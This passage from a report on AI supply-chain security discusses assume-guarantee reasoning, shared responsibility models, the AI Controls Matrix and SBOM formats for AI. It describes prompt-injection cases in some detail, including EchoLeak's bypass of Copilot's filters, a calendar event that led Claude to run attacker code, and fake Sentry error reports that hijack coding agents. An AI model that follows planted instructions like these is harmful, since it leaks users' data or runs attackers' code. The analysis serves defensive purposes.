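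The insurer can make matters worse by using the same model as its filter, to screen each invoice for hidden instructions before the assistant reads it. The insurer can then promise only that the screening works if the model resists those instructions (R → F). The provider promises only that the model resists them if the text has been screened (F → R). Each promise depends on the other's result, so together they establish neither R nor F.

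They may not. Maier, in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, sets a valid argument beside the circular one. In the insurer's terms they look like this:

| Argument | One party's promise | The other party's promise | Conclusion that F and R are both true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-circular | F, with no conditions | F → R | Valid |
| Circular | R → F | F → R | Invalid, because F and R could both be false |

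The non-circular argument works because one party does its part unconditionally. An insurer could do this with a filter that doesn't depend on the model, or avoid the question by never letting the assistant read strangers' documents.

Some circular promises are still useful, however. Abadi and Lamport describe two processes that each keep copying the other's value, starting from 0. If each must stay at 0 for as long as the other does, both stay there forever, because neither can change first. But if each must eventually reach 1 provided the other does, both meet the requirement even though neither ever reaches 1. Abadi and Lamport call failures of this second kind "sins of omission", because neither process breaks a rule at any particular moment. Similarly, if two companies each promise to install a filter once the other has, both can keep their promises without either installing one.

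The difference suggests a better way to word a promise. Abadi and Lamport once used the plain form, "if A, then G", but later replaced it with a stronger one in which the guarantee must hold for at least one step longer than the assumption. Under the stronger form, the provider and the insurer would each need some protection of its own in place from the first invoice, and either could stop only after the other had failed.

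Maier also proved a limit on what checking the parts separately can show. Logicians can make circular rules safe by adding conditions, but if none of these conditions involves both components at once, the rule will either allow some false conclusions or exclude some true ones. The proof is about abstract systems and doesn't directly apply to companies, but the audits under AIS-02 have a similar problem because they examine the model provider's baseline and the platform provider's baseline without comparing them.

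### Guarantees about a model are statistical

So far R has been either true or false. No provider can honestly promise that a language model will resist every hidden instruction anyone might write. What it can offer is a rate from its tests, and the promise becomes something like this:

P(attack succeeds | attack drawn from D) ≤ ε

Here D is the collection of attacks and situations in the test, and ε is a small number such as 1%. The promise makes the easily overlooked assumption that attacks in real use resemble those in D.

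A measured attack success rate is an average over the wordings the tester chose, and an attacker has every reason to choose differently. If exactly one of 1,000 ways of wording a hidden instruction works, a tester who picks wordings at random will measure a success rate of 0.1%. An attacker who has found the working one will succeed every time against the same model, even though the test result was correct.

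An engineer can make the assumption true for a circuit by fitting a power supply that never delivers the wrong voltage, but there is no equivalent for text. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on a Microsoft assistant, points out that an application can't check free text against a strict format as it can structured data such as an account number. In Common Criteria terms, attacks unlike the ones tested belong in the list of threats. They can't properly be ruled out by an assumption about the environment, because nobody in the environment can ensure that attackers won't use them.

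Tests of a model may not apply to a company's product, even when nobody is attacking it. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), from an industry consortium, covered adults chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and warned that a good result didn't necessarily apply to financial advice or customer service. Some of the engineers Lewis and colleagues interviewed had received test data from model developers, but it left out the cases that matter most for security, which are faulty inputs and data unlike anything in training.

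Adding a second layer of protection helps less than one might expect from each layer's failure rate. Suppose the insurer's filter misses 10% of the attacks in a test set and the model, on its own, follows 5% of them. If the failures are independent, only 0.5% get past both. But if the wordings that fool the model also fool the filter, 5% get past both, and the filter adds nothing. Safety engineers call this a common mode failure, in which one cause defeats several protections at once. McDermid and colleagues suggest using the idea to judge the strength of AI guardrails. It seems especially apt for security, since an attacker who knows about both layers will look for wordings that beat both. The independence of the two layers is a security assumption that neither the provider nor the insurer can test without access to the other's part.

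### The insurer's assumptions, one by one

The table shows how mismatches might arise across the insurer's whole system.

| Assumption | Who makes it | Who was thought to meet it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application removes hidden instructions before the model reads a document | Model provider | Insurer | The insurer has no filter, so a hidden line in an invoice reaches the model |
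| The model ignores hidden instructions | Insurer | Model provider | The model follows a few of them and recommends paying a false claim |
| The injection filter in the model provider's own products also runs on the platform | Insurer | Platform provider | The platform doesn't have that filter, and nothing else screens what the tools return |
| The policy search returns only files that the current user may see | Insurer | Platform provider | The search uses one account with access to everything, so a hidden instruction can fetch another customer's medical report |
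| Only trusted staff supply text to the assistant | Platform provider | Insurer | Strangers' invoices enter a service whose default settings suit trusted text |
| A person checks every payment | Model provider | Insurer | Staff approve drafts in bulk without opening the invoices |
| The model behind the product name is the one that the provider tested | Insurer | Platform provider | The platform has switched to a compressed copy, and the published test results may no longer apply |

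The first two rows list the two promises about F and R. Either company could have found the gap by asking the other a single question, but neither had a reason to ask because each believed it knew the answer.

Payment approval failed in a different way. The provider stated its expectation, the insurer agreed, and the insurer's software does require a click. But the provider meant that somebody would read the invoice, while the insurer's staff thought they only had to press the button. Anyone stating an assumption about people needs to specify what those people should look at, and preferably how many cases one person can check in an hour.

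The policy search has little to do with the model. Even if the insurer knew exactly how well the model resists injection, it would still need the platform provider to tell it which account the search tool uses. That account determines how much a single successful attack can expose.

The insurer would catch most of these mismatches simply by looking, for each assumption, for a written statement that the other party provides the protection for this product and this version. If it finds none, it should treat the protection as absent until somebody confirms it. This is close to the Common Criteria rule that every assumption needs a matching objective, except that the insurer also has to guess what its suppliers assume about it, and it can't check for mismatches in assumptions they never wrote down.

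### Two incidents

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an email containing disguised instructions. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and leak confidential data, all without the employee clicking on anything.

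According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft protected Copilot with a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule that limited the domains from which an answer could load content. The researchers got past all of them. The classifier missed instructions that read like ordinary business text, and the link filter didn't recognise every kind of link. The approved domains included a Microsoft service that could pass a request to an outside address. Whoever approved that domain presumably assumed that data sent to a Microsoft address would stay with Microsoft.

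Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a full fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer that had used the flaw.

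Better communication with customers would have helped only a little. Microsoft couldn't have warned them about a flaw it didn't know of. It could have told them plainly that Copilot reads outsiders' emails alongside internal files and that its filters catch only some injections. A cautious customer might then have wanted to keep outside email away from Copilot, but would have needed a setting to do so, and Reddy and Gujral mention such settings only as something Microsoft reportedly added with its patches. Communication within Microsoft might have helped more, if the people responsible for Copilot's browser rule had known what the approved service could do. The main remedy was still engineering. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside text from trusted text and reducing the assistant's access.

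A similar flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user connected it to Gmail. The stolen data would have left from the servers that ran the research agent, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, so a company watching its own computers and browsers might have seen nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August, with no evidence of a campaign against real victims. If a baseline had included one sentence explaining that the agent's web requests come from the provider's servers, security teams would have known that their monitoring didn't cover those requests.

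In the other incident, the developers had followed Google's advice. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with its requests to identify itself. For more than a decade, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Google Maps were not secret, and had them paste their Maps keys into the public code of web pages. *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (Leon, February 2026) showed that this advice had become dangerous. If anyone on a project enabled access to Google's Gemini models, the project's existing unrestricted keys could start working for Gemini too, without warning from Google. A stranger could then copy a key from the web page, read files the project had uploaded to Gemini and run up charges.

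Leon's team at Truffle Security searched a public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. Some belonged to large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. The team reported the problem to Google on 21 November, and Google replied four days later that this was intended behaviour. Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December, after the team sent examples from Google's own websites. Truffle Security later relayed accounts from users, including a small business owner with a $10,000 bill and a developer who reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a Gemini key being stolen.

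The developers' assumption that a published key could do no harm was correct when they made it, but a change upstream later made it false. Garlan and colleagues added this kind of mismatch to their account in 2009. The people who had to act were also hard to reach, since someone who enabled Gemini for a quick experiment might never have heard of a Maps key that a colleague had published three years earlier.

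Google could clearly have helped by showing a warning, with a list of the affected keys, whenever somebody enabled Gemini on a project that already had API keys. But the exposed keys on Google's own sites, one of them public since at least February 2023, suggest that notices alone would have missed many people. Google's eventual fix depended less on anyone reading a message. Since 19 June 2026, the Gemini API has rejected unrestricted keys, so an old Maps key that nobody has changed no longer gives access to Gemini.

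## Dividing security duties among the parties

A shared responsibility model is a written division of security tasks between a service's provider and its customer. If the insurer and its model provider had agreed on one that covered hidden instructions in invoices, neither could have kept assuming that the other was handling those instructions.

### From cloud computing to AI

The idea comes from cloud computing, where the division depends on how much the customer rents. NIST, the US standards agency, defined three types of cloud service. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents machines and manages the software on them. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also runs the operating system and development tools, and the customer supplies an application. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer rents a finished application and mostly manages its own users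 and data.

In *Generative AI*, Manral (2023) proposed extending these three types to AI applications. A company that trains a model on rented machines has to filter prompts itself and check where its data and starting model came from. If the company calls a hosted model instead, the provider is responsible for securing the model and its training data. The provider may also supply some of the prompt filtering, and the customer does the rest. Manral doesn't say where the provider's filtering stops and the customer's starts, which is what the insurer most needs to know.

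The SaaS case is more confusing because it involves three parties, while Manral's scheme has only two. Manral makes the provider responsible for the model but leaves application security and much of the prompt filtering to the "AI service user", a term for companies that build applications on AI services. That could mean the software vendor or the business that subscribes to the vendor's product.

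Microsoft also divides duties by type of service, but adds three layers. The platform layer runs the model, the application layer connects it to data and plugins, and the usage layer covers how people use the result. Security duties "generally reside with whoever performs the tasks" in a layer, though a provider may let customers configure some of the controls. Microsoft advises companies to start with finished products such as its own Copilot, because these leave the customer with the least to secure.

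This advice benefits Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but is reasonable for a customer with few security staff. The customer does give up some ability to protect itself, since only Microsoft can fix some vulnerabilities, such as EchoLeak.

### One task under two schemes

Suppose the insurer wants its assistant to draft payments but never release them. Under Microsoft's division, the company that has to enforce this limit depends on what the insurer bought:

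| What the insurer uses | Who limits the payments tool |
|---|---|
| A finished assistant (SaaS) | The vendor, which may give the insurer a setting for it |
| A hosted model in the insurer's own application (PaaS) | The insurer, because connections to tools belong to the application layer |
| A model the insurer runs on rented machines (IaaS) | The insurer, which also has to build or buy the platform's filters |

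In this example, the insurer and its platform provider each built part of the same layer. The provider wrote the payments tool and the insurer switched it on, so "whoever performs the tasks" could mean either company, although the insurer's use of a hosted model suggests that the security duty is its own.

The AI Controls Matrix takes a different approach. Its controls STA-02 to STA-07 describe a process for dividing duties:

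- **STA-02:** write a policy for applying the shared responsibility model.
- **STA-03:** apply the model throughout the supply chain.
- **STA-04:** tell customers how it affects them.
- **STA-05:** settle who owns each control in the matrix.
- **STA-06:** review the resulting documents.
- **STA-07:** carry out and audit the company's own share.

None of these controls determines who limits the payments tool. AIS-11, on security boundaries for agents, comes closer. The Cloud Security Alliance asks every party, including the model provider, to define boundaries for each agent based on roles and the sensitivity of the data, but the model provider doesn't know about this insurer's payments tool. The only advice specific to model providers is about isolating the environments where they train models.

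The Cloud Security Alliance tells platform providers to enforce rules that block workloads that cross a boundary. It also tells application providers to filter prompts, limit the rate of requests, and hold AI components to the same boundaries as their other back-end services. The last duty is the most relevant to the insurer. If its payment system wouldn't let a trainee's account release £50,000, it shouldn't let the assistant do so either.

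Under another control, AIS-13, both the platform provider and the application provider run tools in sandboxes, which are isolated environments. A sandbox can stop a compromised tool from reaching other systems, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from making a fraudulent payment through the payments tool, because that tool is meant to make payments.

The companies therefore have to write the answer themselves under STA-05. A useful entry would break the task into parts:

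- The insurer decides that the assistant may draft payments but not release them.
- The platform provider runs the payments tool under an account that has no power to release money.
- The model provider reports how often hidden instructions make the model misuse a tool.
- The insurer checks the limit by trying to release a payment through the assistant.

Microsoft's division is quicker to use, because a customer only needs to know which type of service it has bought. The Alliance's process takes far more work, but it suits a system with separate model and platform providers, where the type of service isn't enough to determine each party's duties.

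### Two meanings of SSRM

All six controls use the abbreviation SSRM. It stands for "Shared Security Responsibility Model" in the text of STA-02, but the Cloud Security Alliance expands it as "Supply Chain Security Risk Management" in the implementation guidance for the same control.

Sharing responsibility means agreeing with other companies on who does what, whereas managing supply chain risk means working out which suppliers could cause harm and how to reduce that risk. A company can do much of the second without talking to its customers. A model provider that followed the STA-02 and STA-03 guidance could rate its data suppliers, train its staff and monitor its risks without ever telling the insurer which tasks were the insurer's. An auditor who read the abbreviation the same way might accept a register of supplier risks as evidence.

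STA-05 can lead to the same mistake. Its text covers who owns each control in the whole matrix, but the guidance gives risk assessments, audits and "supply chain-related issues" as examples of what owners oversee. The items written for model providers assign ownership only to teams inside the company, such as its engineers and lawyers. A provider could assign all of those owners without settling any question of which company is responsible for what.

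Under the guidance on STA-04, providers should tell customers which controls the provider implements and which are left to the customer, partly through a Model Security Manifest. The suggested division is for model providers to handle development, validation and delivery, and for customers to handle integration security, monitoring of use and incident response. This might suit a company that downloads weights, but it suits a hosted model less well because the host may be the only party that can see an attack spreading across many customers.

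### Four meanings of responsibility

People who argue about who is responsible for a security problem may mean at least four things. They may mean the party that can fix it, the party with the assigned job of fixing it, the party that is liable for the harm, or the party that knows about it. For a hidden instruction in an invoice, these could be different companies:

| Meaning | The hidden instruction |
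|---|---|
| Ability | The model provider can make the attack work less often. The insurer and the platform provider can limit the damage. |
| Assignment | Possibly nobody, if no agreement mentions invoices |
| Liability | Probably the insurer first, since it paid the false claim. Contracts and the law determine whether it can recover the money. |
| Knowledge | The model provider knows its test results, the platform provider knows what the tool's account can do, and the insurer knows that strangers send it invoices. |

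No party can eliminate prompt injection. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, called it an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). It was still the top risk on OWASP's latest list for applications built on language models (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

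The party able to do the security work is often not the party liable for failures, because of who writes the contract. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) observe in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that AI service providers usually offer standard terms, which reserve the right to change or withdraw the service and disclaim liability for what happens when customers use it. A provider with many customers depends only a little on each one, but a customer may have built its business on the provider. The division of duties can therefore depend more on bargaining power than on who is able to do the work.

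Security researchers disagree about whether prompt injection is a vulnerability, and the label affects who is expected to fix it. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argues that injection is usually just the way an attack is delivered. About 95% of the time, by Thacker's estimate, the real flaw is what developers allow the model to do after an injection. That would make most cases the application provider's responsibility. The estimate is a practitioner's impression, and Thacker says that confusion over the label costs Thacker and other bug bounty hunters money.

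In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Miessler replies that the model's failure to separate instructions from data is itself a vulnerability. It is much like SQL injection, an older attack in which a database treats a user's text as a command. Organisations may have to accept the risk, as the Pope accepts the risk of meeting crowds, but Miessler argues that the flaw is still a vulnerability even if they accept it.

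mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) takes a third view, in which successful injections demonstrate choices that vendors have made between power and safety, and "which users are forced to live with".

Thacker's view is the better guide for the insurer now, because the insurer can change the assistant's permissions but can't retrain the model. If everyone treated prompt injection as purely an application problem, though, model providers would have less reason to keep reducing it through training and filters.

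### The argument for allocation

The case for dividing up duties rests on a simple argument:

1. The parties can list every security task.
2. Every task has an owner that is able to do it.
3. Every owner knows which tasks it owns.
4. Therefore, nobody misses a task.

The matrix shows that a long list of security tasks is possible, but Cobbe and colleagues doubt that any list made in advance can be complete, because the supply chain can change with the data. In their example, one service detects a face in a video, which triggers a second service to identify the person, which may trigger a third to record the sighting and raise an alert. It may not be clear which companies are involved until the system has produced its result.

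Later work supports this concern. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence about which organisations are connected as still relatively underdeveloped. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk can arise from how several companies' technologies interact, and may not appear until somebody uses the finished system. In that case, no single company would have had a reason to list the risk.

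The insurer can still make its own list more complete by giving the assistant fewer tools. If the assistant has three tools, the insurer can check what an attacker could do by combining any two of them. The insurer can't do this if the assistant may install new tools or choose among hundreds.

No company can fulfill a duty to "prevent prompt injection." According to Cobbe and colleagues, often no company has enough knowledge of, or control over, both how a model was made and how it is used to assess the risks reliably. They also warn against assigning the job to someone downstream anyway. Writing about an early draft of the EU's AI Act, they argued that companies given duties they could never meet might pretend to meet them.

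It helps to divide security duties into smaller tasks. For example, the platform provider can't prevent prompt injection, but it can remove one account's permission to release money. Some risk could remain even after the parties complete every task, because an assistant might still recommend that a tired claims handler approve a false claim. The parties should also assign someone to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

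Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see its supply chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but may know nothing about the rest. The insurer might not know that its platform provider sends documents to another firm for text recognition, in which case it can hardly agree on security duties with that firm.

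Companies in the supply chain can also keep their knowledge of risks to themselves, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason. Cobbe and colleagues propose remedies such as tracking data as it passes between companies and having providers check who their customers are, but note that such checks reveal only a step or two of the chain.

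Even vendors' public policies can leave it unclear who is responsible for a vulnerability. *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (2026), a study of how 264 AI vendors handle reports of security flaws, found that some vendors explicitly invite reports of AI vulnerabilities, some exclude these vulnerabilities or offer no way to report them, and some don't mention them. If a policy doesn't mention them, neither a customer nor a researcher who makes a model follow hidden instructions can tell whether the vendor considers this its problem.

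Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow without a fourth, that owners do their tasks. An owner can know its task and be able to do it but still not do it, like the insurer's staff who approve payments in bulk without opening the invoices. STA-07 addresses this by having each company audit its own share, but if two companies have each listed a task as the other's, both could pass their audits without either doing it.

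When it isn't clear who should own a task, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends allocating responsibility by each party's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria can point to different companies. For security tasks, it seems best to start with the capacity to prevent harm, because an attack will still succeed if the only company assigned to stop it can't. Knowledge is easier to transfer than that capacity, since one company can tell another what it knows.

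### Two vendors that declined a fix

A dispute about Anthropic's Claude Desktop Extensions began in February 2026. These extensions connect Claude to programs on a user's computer through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools. LayerX, a browser security company, wrote in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* that the extensions run with full access to the computer, whereas a browser isolates its own extensions.

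LayerX's researchers created a calendar event named "Task Management" whose description contained instructions to download code from a website and run it. The user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". Claude read the event, passed its instructions to an extension that could run programs, and ran the attacker's code without asking for confirmation. LayerX rated the attack's severity at 10 out of 10 and called it "zero-click", although the user had to type the request.

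Anthropic decided not to fix the problem at that time. It said the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to AI Power Ranking's *Critical Zero-Click Vulnerability Discovered in Claude Desktop Extensions*. A threat model describes which attacks a developer intends to defend against. PointGuard AI, a security vendor, reported that Anthropic also reasoned that users configure the permissions themselves. By that reasoning, someone who installs an extension that can run any program has chosen to allow it.

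CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026) frames the disagreement as whether AI vendors should ship locked-down products or customers' security chiefs should change the settings to suit their business. Neither side seems to have disputed what happened.

LayerX argues that the flaw lies in how the tools are combined. A calendar is low-risk and an extension that runs programs is high-risk, but Claude decides by itself when to pass data from one to the other. LayerX sees no legitimate reason for Claude to do this unless the user has given informed consent at least once. It recommended that nobody use MCP connectors on systems where security matters, and suggested that vendors resist fixing the flaw because they would have to restrict the model's autonomy or redesign how the connectors trust each other.

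Anthropic has a point about the extension that runs programs, which is dangerous by design and which the user chose to install. But its argument is weaker for the combination of that extension and the calendar connector. A user could install the connector in March and the extension in June without considering what they might do together. Installing both made the user responsible for the combination without informing them of its risks. The user could remove one of them, but Anthropic was better placed to add a confirmation step between them because it controls how Claude uses both.

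A similar dispute arose over Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Sentry is built to accept reports with almost any content, so an attacker can send a fake one containing instructions. When a developer asks a coding agent to look into recent errors, the agent may read the fake report and follow its instructions. Tenet Security found the problem and told Sentry about it on 3 June. By Tenet's account, relayed by Forkast, Sentry acknowledged the findings the same day but declined to fix the root cause, calling the problem "technically not defensible". It did add a filter that blocked one specific string.

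Vaughan (2026) reports in *Agentjacking* that Sentry left the deeper fix to model vendors and agent developers, and thinks this was honest about how Sentry's service works. It is hard to see what else Sentry could have done at the point where reports arrive, since an instruction that harms an agent can look like ordinary text in an error message. Forkast accepts that Sentry may be right but notes that Sentry's customers remain just as exposed.

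Anthropic had passed the duty to its users, while Sentry passed it to the companies that make models and agents. Each had a reason, but the parties receiving the duty had not agreed to it. Vendors also don't always treat prompt injection the same way. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak but rejected four reports about Copilot from the engineer John Russell because they didn't meet its criteria for a vulnerability, according to TecnetOne's *Copilot and Prompt Injection*.

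In Tenet's tests, agents followed the fake reports even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data, so a company can't solve the problem with a better prompt. But it can limit the damage, without waiting for Sentry or the model vendors, by giving its agents separate accounts with fewer rights. In the attack Vaughan describes, the agent was using the developer's own credentials.

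## Documents and machine-readable records that carry the baseline

A model provider can pass on its security baseline through system cards and developer documentation, the Cloud Security Alliance's Model Security Manifest, a software bill of materials, and signatures on the model's files. Some of these are better suited to people reading them and others to software processing them. The insurer would need a combination, and no machine-readable record has a standard place for several of the things it most needs to know.

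### System cards and developer documentation

System cards have room for explanation, which matters most for test results. Anthropic could explain in its card that the successful attacks in its Fable 5.1 coding tests were on a fallback model, but a form with a single box for "attack success rate" would have had no room for that.

However, each provider decides what to put in its card and how to arrange it. The insurer could use an AI model to extract the figures, but not to recover test conditions the provider had left out. Model cards, the shorter descriptions that come with many downloadable models, have the same problem. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, they are mostly unstructured text, according to OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*.

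A system card also describes the model as it was at release. Developer documentation is a better place for things that change, such as default settings, data retention and the filters on a particular service. But the provider can edit the documentation at any time, so a company that relies on it should at least keep a dated copy.

### The Model Security Manifest

Under control STA-04 of the AI Controls Matrix, the Cloud Security Alliance asks model providers to write Model Security Manifests for application providers. A manifest should explain how the provider secured its data sources and training environment and how it validated the model.

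The rest of what the Alliance wants is scattered over six other controls:

- **STA-06:** before delivery, check that the manifest is accurate about development processes, training data sources, security controls and "performance baselines".
- **STA-07:** update it when controls change, and have a procedure for handing it over.
- **STA-12:** check that licensing agreements still contain suitable obligations to deliver it.
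- **STA-13:** record the results of the provider's yearly internal assessment, including gaps in its security practices.
- **STA-14:** record whether the provider's own suppliers comply with its requirements.
- **STA-15:** describe how the provider governs its security and that of its supply chain.

The gaps under STA-13 could be the most useful part, since most of the other contents are practices. But a provider may not be candid about its own shortcomings in a document for customers.

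In these controls, the Alliance doesn't specify a template, file format or required fields for the manifest. One provider could send two pages and another 200, and software couldn't compare them. It's unclear whether a manifest has to include attack success rates. They might count as performance baselines, but the Alliance mentions adversarial test results separately, as part of the provider's development records. Instructions for customers on configuring and monitoring the model are also a separate item under STA-04.

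It is also odd that the Alliance addresses the manifest only to application providers, when the baseline under AIS-02 goes to platform providers too. The insurer may have no direct contact with the model provider, while the platform provider probably does. An insurer that wants a manifest would do well to send the model provider its own list of questions, through the platform provider if necessary.

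### The SBOM for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a structured list of the components in a piece of software and where they came from. When someone finds a flaw in a component, an organisation can search its SBOMs for that component instead of writing to every supplier. An SBOM for AI also covers models and datasets.

On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, published a list of "minimum elements" for these records. It is voluntary guidance, and it has 50 elements in seven clusters:

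| Cluster | Elements | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself, including its author, date, format and signature, and how components depend on each other |
| System Level Properties | 9 | The whole AI system, including its components, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, training, properties and licence |
| Dataset Properties | 10 | Each dataset's contents, origin, sensitivity and licence |
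| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of its hardware |
| Security Properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, the producer's security contact file and known vulnerabilities |
| Key Performance Indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operational figures such as uptime |

**Identifying the model.** The Models cluster has separate elements for the model's name, which is for people, and its identifier, which software can look up in a database. Other elements give the version, the date of the last update, the producer, a hash (a short fingerprint that software computes from the model file) and the name of the hash algorithm. An author who has no access to the file should mark the hash as unknown, as the insurer would have to do if it wrote its own record for a hosted model.

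A model's lineage, meaning the earlier models it came from, has no element of its own. The working group puts it in the model description, along with capabilities and known limitations. A provider can also record it as a dependency in the Metadata cluster, by stating that one component is largely derived from another. The dependency record is the better place because software can search it for everything built on a base model if someone finds a hidden flaw in that model.

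A hash identifies a file but not a service, so it couldn't distinguish Claude Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards. For a hosted model, the provider also needs to list the system's version and components, including the filters and any fallback model.

**Security properties.** This cluster asks for four things:

- **Security controls:** a description of the general and AI-specific measures in place. The examples include encryption, access controls, training for robustness against attack, prompt injection controls, and filters on inputs and outputs.
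- **Security compliance:** any cybersecurity standards the model or system meets and certifications the producer has obtained.
- **Cybersecurity policy information:** a link to documentation on the producer's security.txt file, a file on a website that gives instructions for reporting security flaws.
- **Vulnerability referencing:** links to databases that show whether attackers can exploit known vulnerabilities in the model or system, so that users can decide whether to deploy it where the risk is known.

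Most of this concerns practices, so a provider could complete the first element by writing "prompt injection controls: yes" without telling the insurer how well the controls work or whether customers of the provider's platform get them. Measurements belong in the "Security metrics" element of the Key Performance Indicators cluster, where the working group gives robustness as an example but doesn't ask how the provider tested it. Known weaknesses can go in the model description. None of the 50 elements covers the security measures the recipient has to supply, so a provider that expects the recipient to have a person approve every payment has no obvious place to record that.

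The working group also considered an element recording how much an AI system can decide on its own, which would help recipients judge how much damage a compromise could do. It left this out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. It also warns that an SBOM for AI isn't sufficient by itself and needs to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

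### How it adds to the general SBOM

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* covers all kinds of software. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it with 17 partner agencies on 29 July 2026, replacing a US list from 2021. It lists 17 data fields, nine about the record and eight about each component. Ten are new, including the component's hash and the author's signature on the record.

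CISA added no fields for AI and referred readers to the G7 list. Although the G7 list came out two months earlier, it has a counterpart for each of the 17 general fields, with ten in the Metadata cluster and seven in the Models cluster. The other 33 elements cover the system, the datasets and further details about models, infrastructure, security and performance.

CISA's general rules let authors leave out files that aren't code. Model weights are numbers, so an author could arguably omit them, even though they determine how the product behaves. The G7 list, by contrast, explicitly includes the weights as something to hash.

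The other difference is that CISA wants exactly one organisation named as the producer of each component, while the G7 list allows several, such as the company that trained the original model and the one that fine-tuned it. If two companies are listed, the insurer can't tell which one to contact about a flaw. It would be clearer to list the base model and the fine-tuned model as separate components with one producer each.

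CISA's rule about missing information would be useful well beyond SBOMs. Under the rule, an SBOM's author should state whether missing information is unknown or withheld, and recipients should have a way to ask about withheld security details. In a baseline, this would let the insurer distinguish a provider that never tested with scanned invoices from one that did but won't share the results.

CISA wants a new SBOM for every version, but cloud software changes so often that this might overwhelm both the producer and the operator. CISA suggests that an interface could supply snapshots on request, which would suit a hosted model whose filters change more often than its weights.

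### What the two main formats can express

The G7 list names the information but doesn't define a file format. CISA identifies two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. OWASP runs CycloneDX, and version 1.7 is also an Ecma International standard, *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). SPDX is a Linux Foundation project.

Both identify models fairly well. OWASP CycloneDX's example for Qwen-7B, an open-weight model, names Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer and Hugging Face as the supplier, which separates the company that trained the model from the site that distributes it. The version is the identifier that Hugging Face's version control system assigned to that exact state of the files. OWASP also shows how to identify a single compressed file when a repository contains several, which matters for security because the provider may have tested only one of them.

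Security is harder to express. OWASP divides a model's description in CycloneDX into parameters, quantitative analysis and design considerations, which have places for benchmark results and technical limitations but no separate part for resistance to attack. According to Ecma International, CycloneDX can also record vulnerabilities, claims, attestations and supporting evidence. A provider could therefore record a claim that its model meets a security requirement and attach the test report. Two providers' claims would be comparable only if both used the same requirement.

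SPDX divides its format into nine "profiles", including ones for AI, datasets and security, and only the core profile is mandatory. To conform to the AI profile in version 3.0.1, a record needs just two licence statements for each AI package. A provider can therefore truthfully say that its record conforms to the AI profile even if the record contains no security information.

SPDX's AI profile has fields for some of a security baseline. ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* shows that a provider can enter limitations, but only as a single piece of text. Each metric is a name and a value, such as "f1", a common measure of accuracy, and 0.4669192 in an example record from SPDX. A provider could enter an attack success rate the same way but would have to invent the name. The *safetyRiskAssessment* field uses EU categories for general product safety and doesn't measure resistance to attack.

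SPDX 3.1 may improve matters. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists updated profiles for AI, datasets and security, and new ones for services and supply chains. SPDX will also be able to record 76 types of relationship between components, up from 59. These changes come from a release candidate, and SPDX warned that some features could change before the final version.

An open-source project, the *Baseline-information Obligations Mapping ontology*, uses 52 rows to match the G7 elements to fields in a development version of SPDX 3.1. It lists no equivalent for CycloneDX. A match shows where to put a piece of information, but two providers may still describe it differently. In *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026), a machine-readable vocabulary of the elements, security metrics and operational indicators both correspond only to the general term "performance metric". Software relying on that term couldn't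 distinguish an attack success rate from a response time.

Friedman and Leiserson (2026) criticize the G7 list in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology. Friedman formerly led CISA's work on SBOMs. The memo argues that a voluntary list can hardly serve as a minimum standard, that the working group didn't involve enough of the people who would use the list, and that elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for companies to complete consistently.

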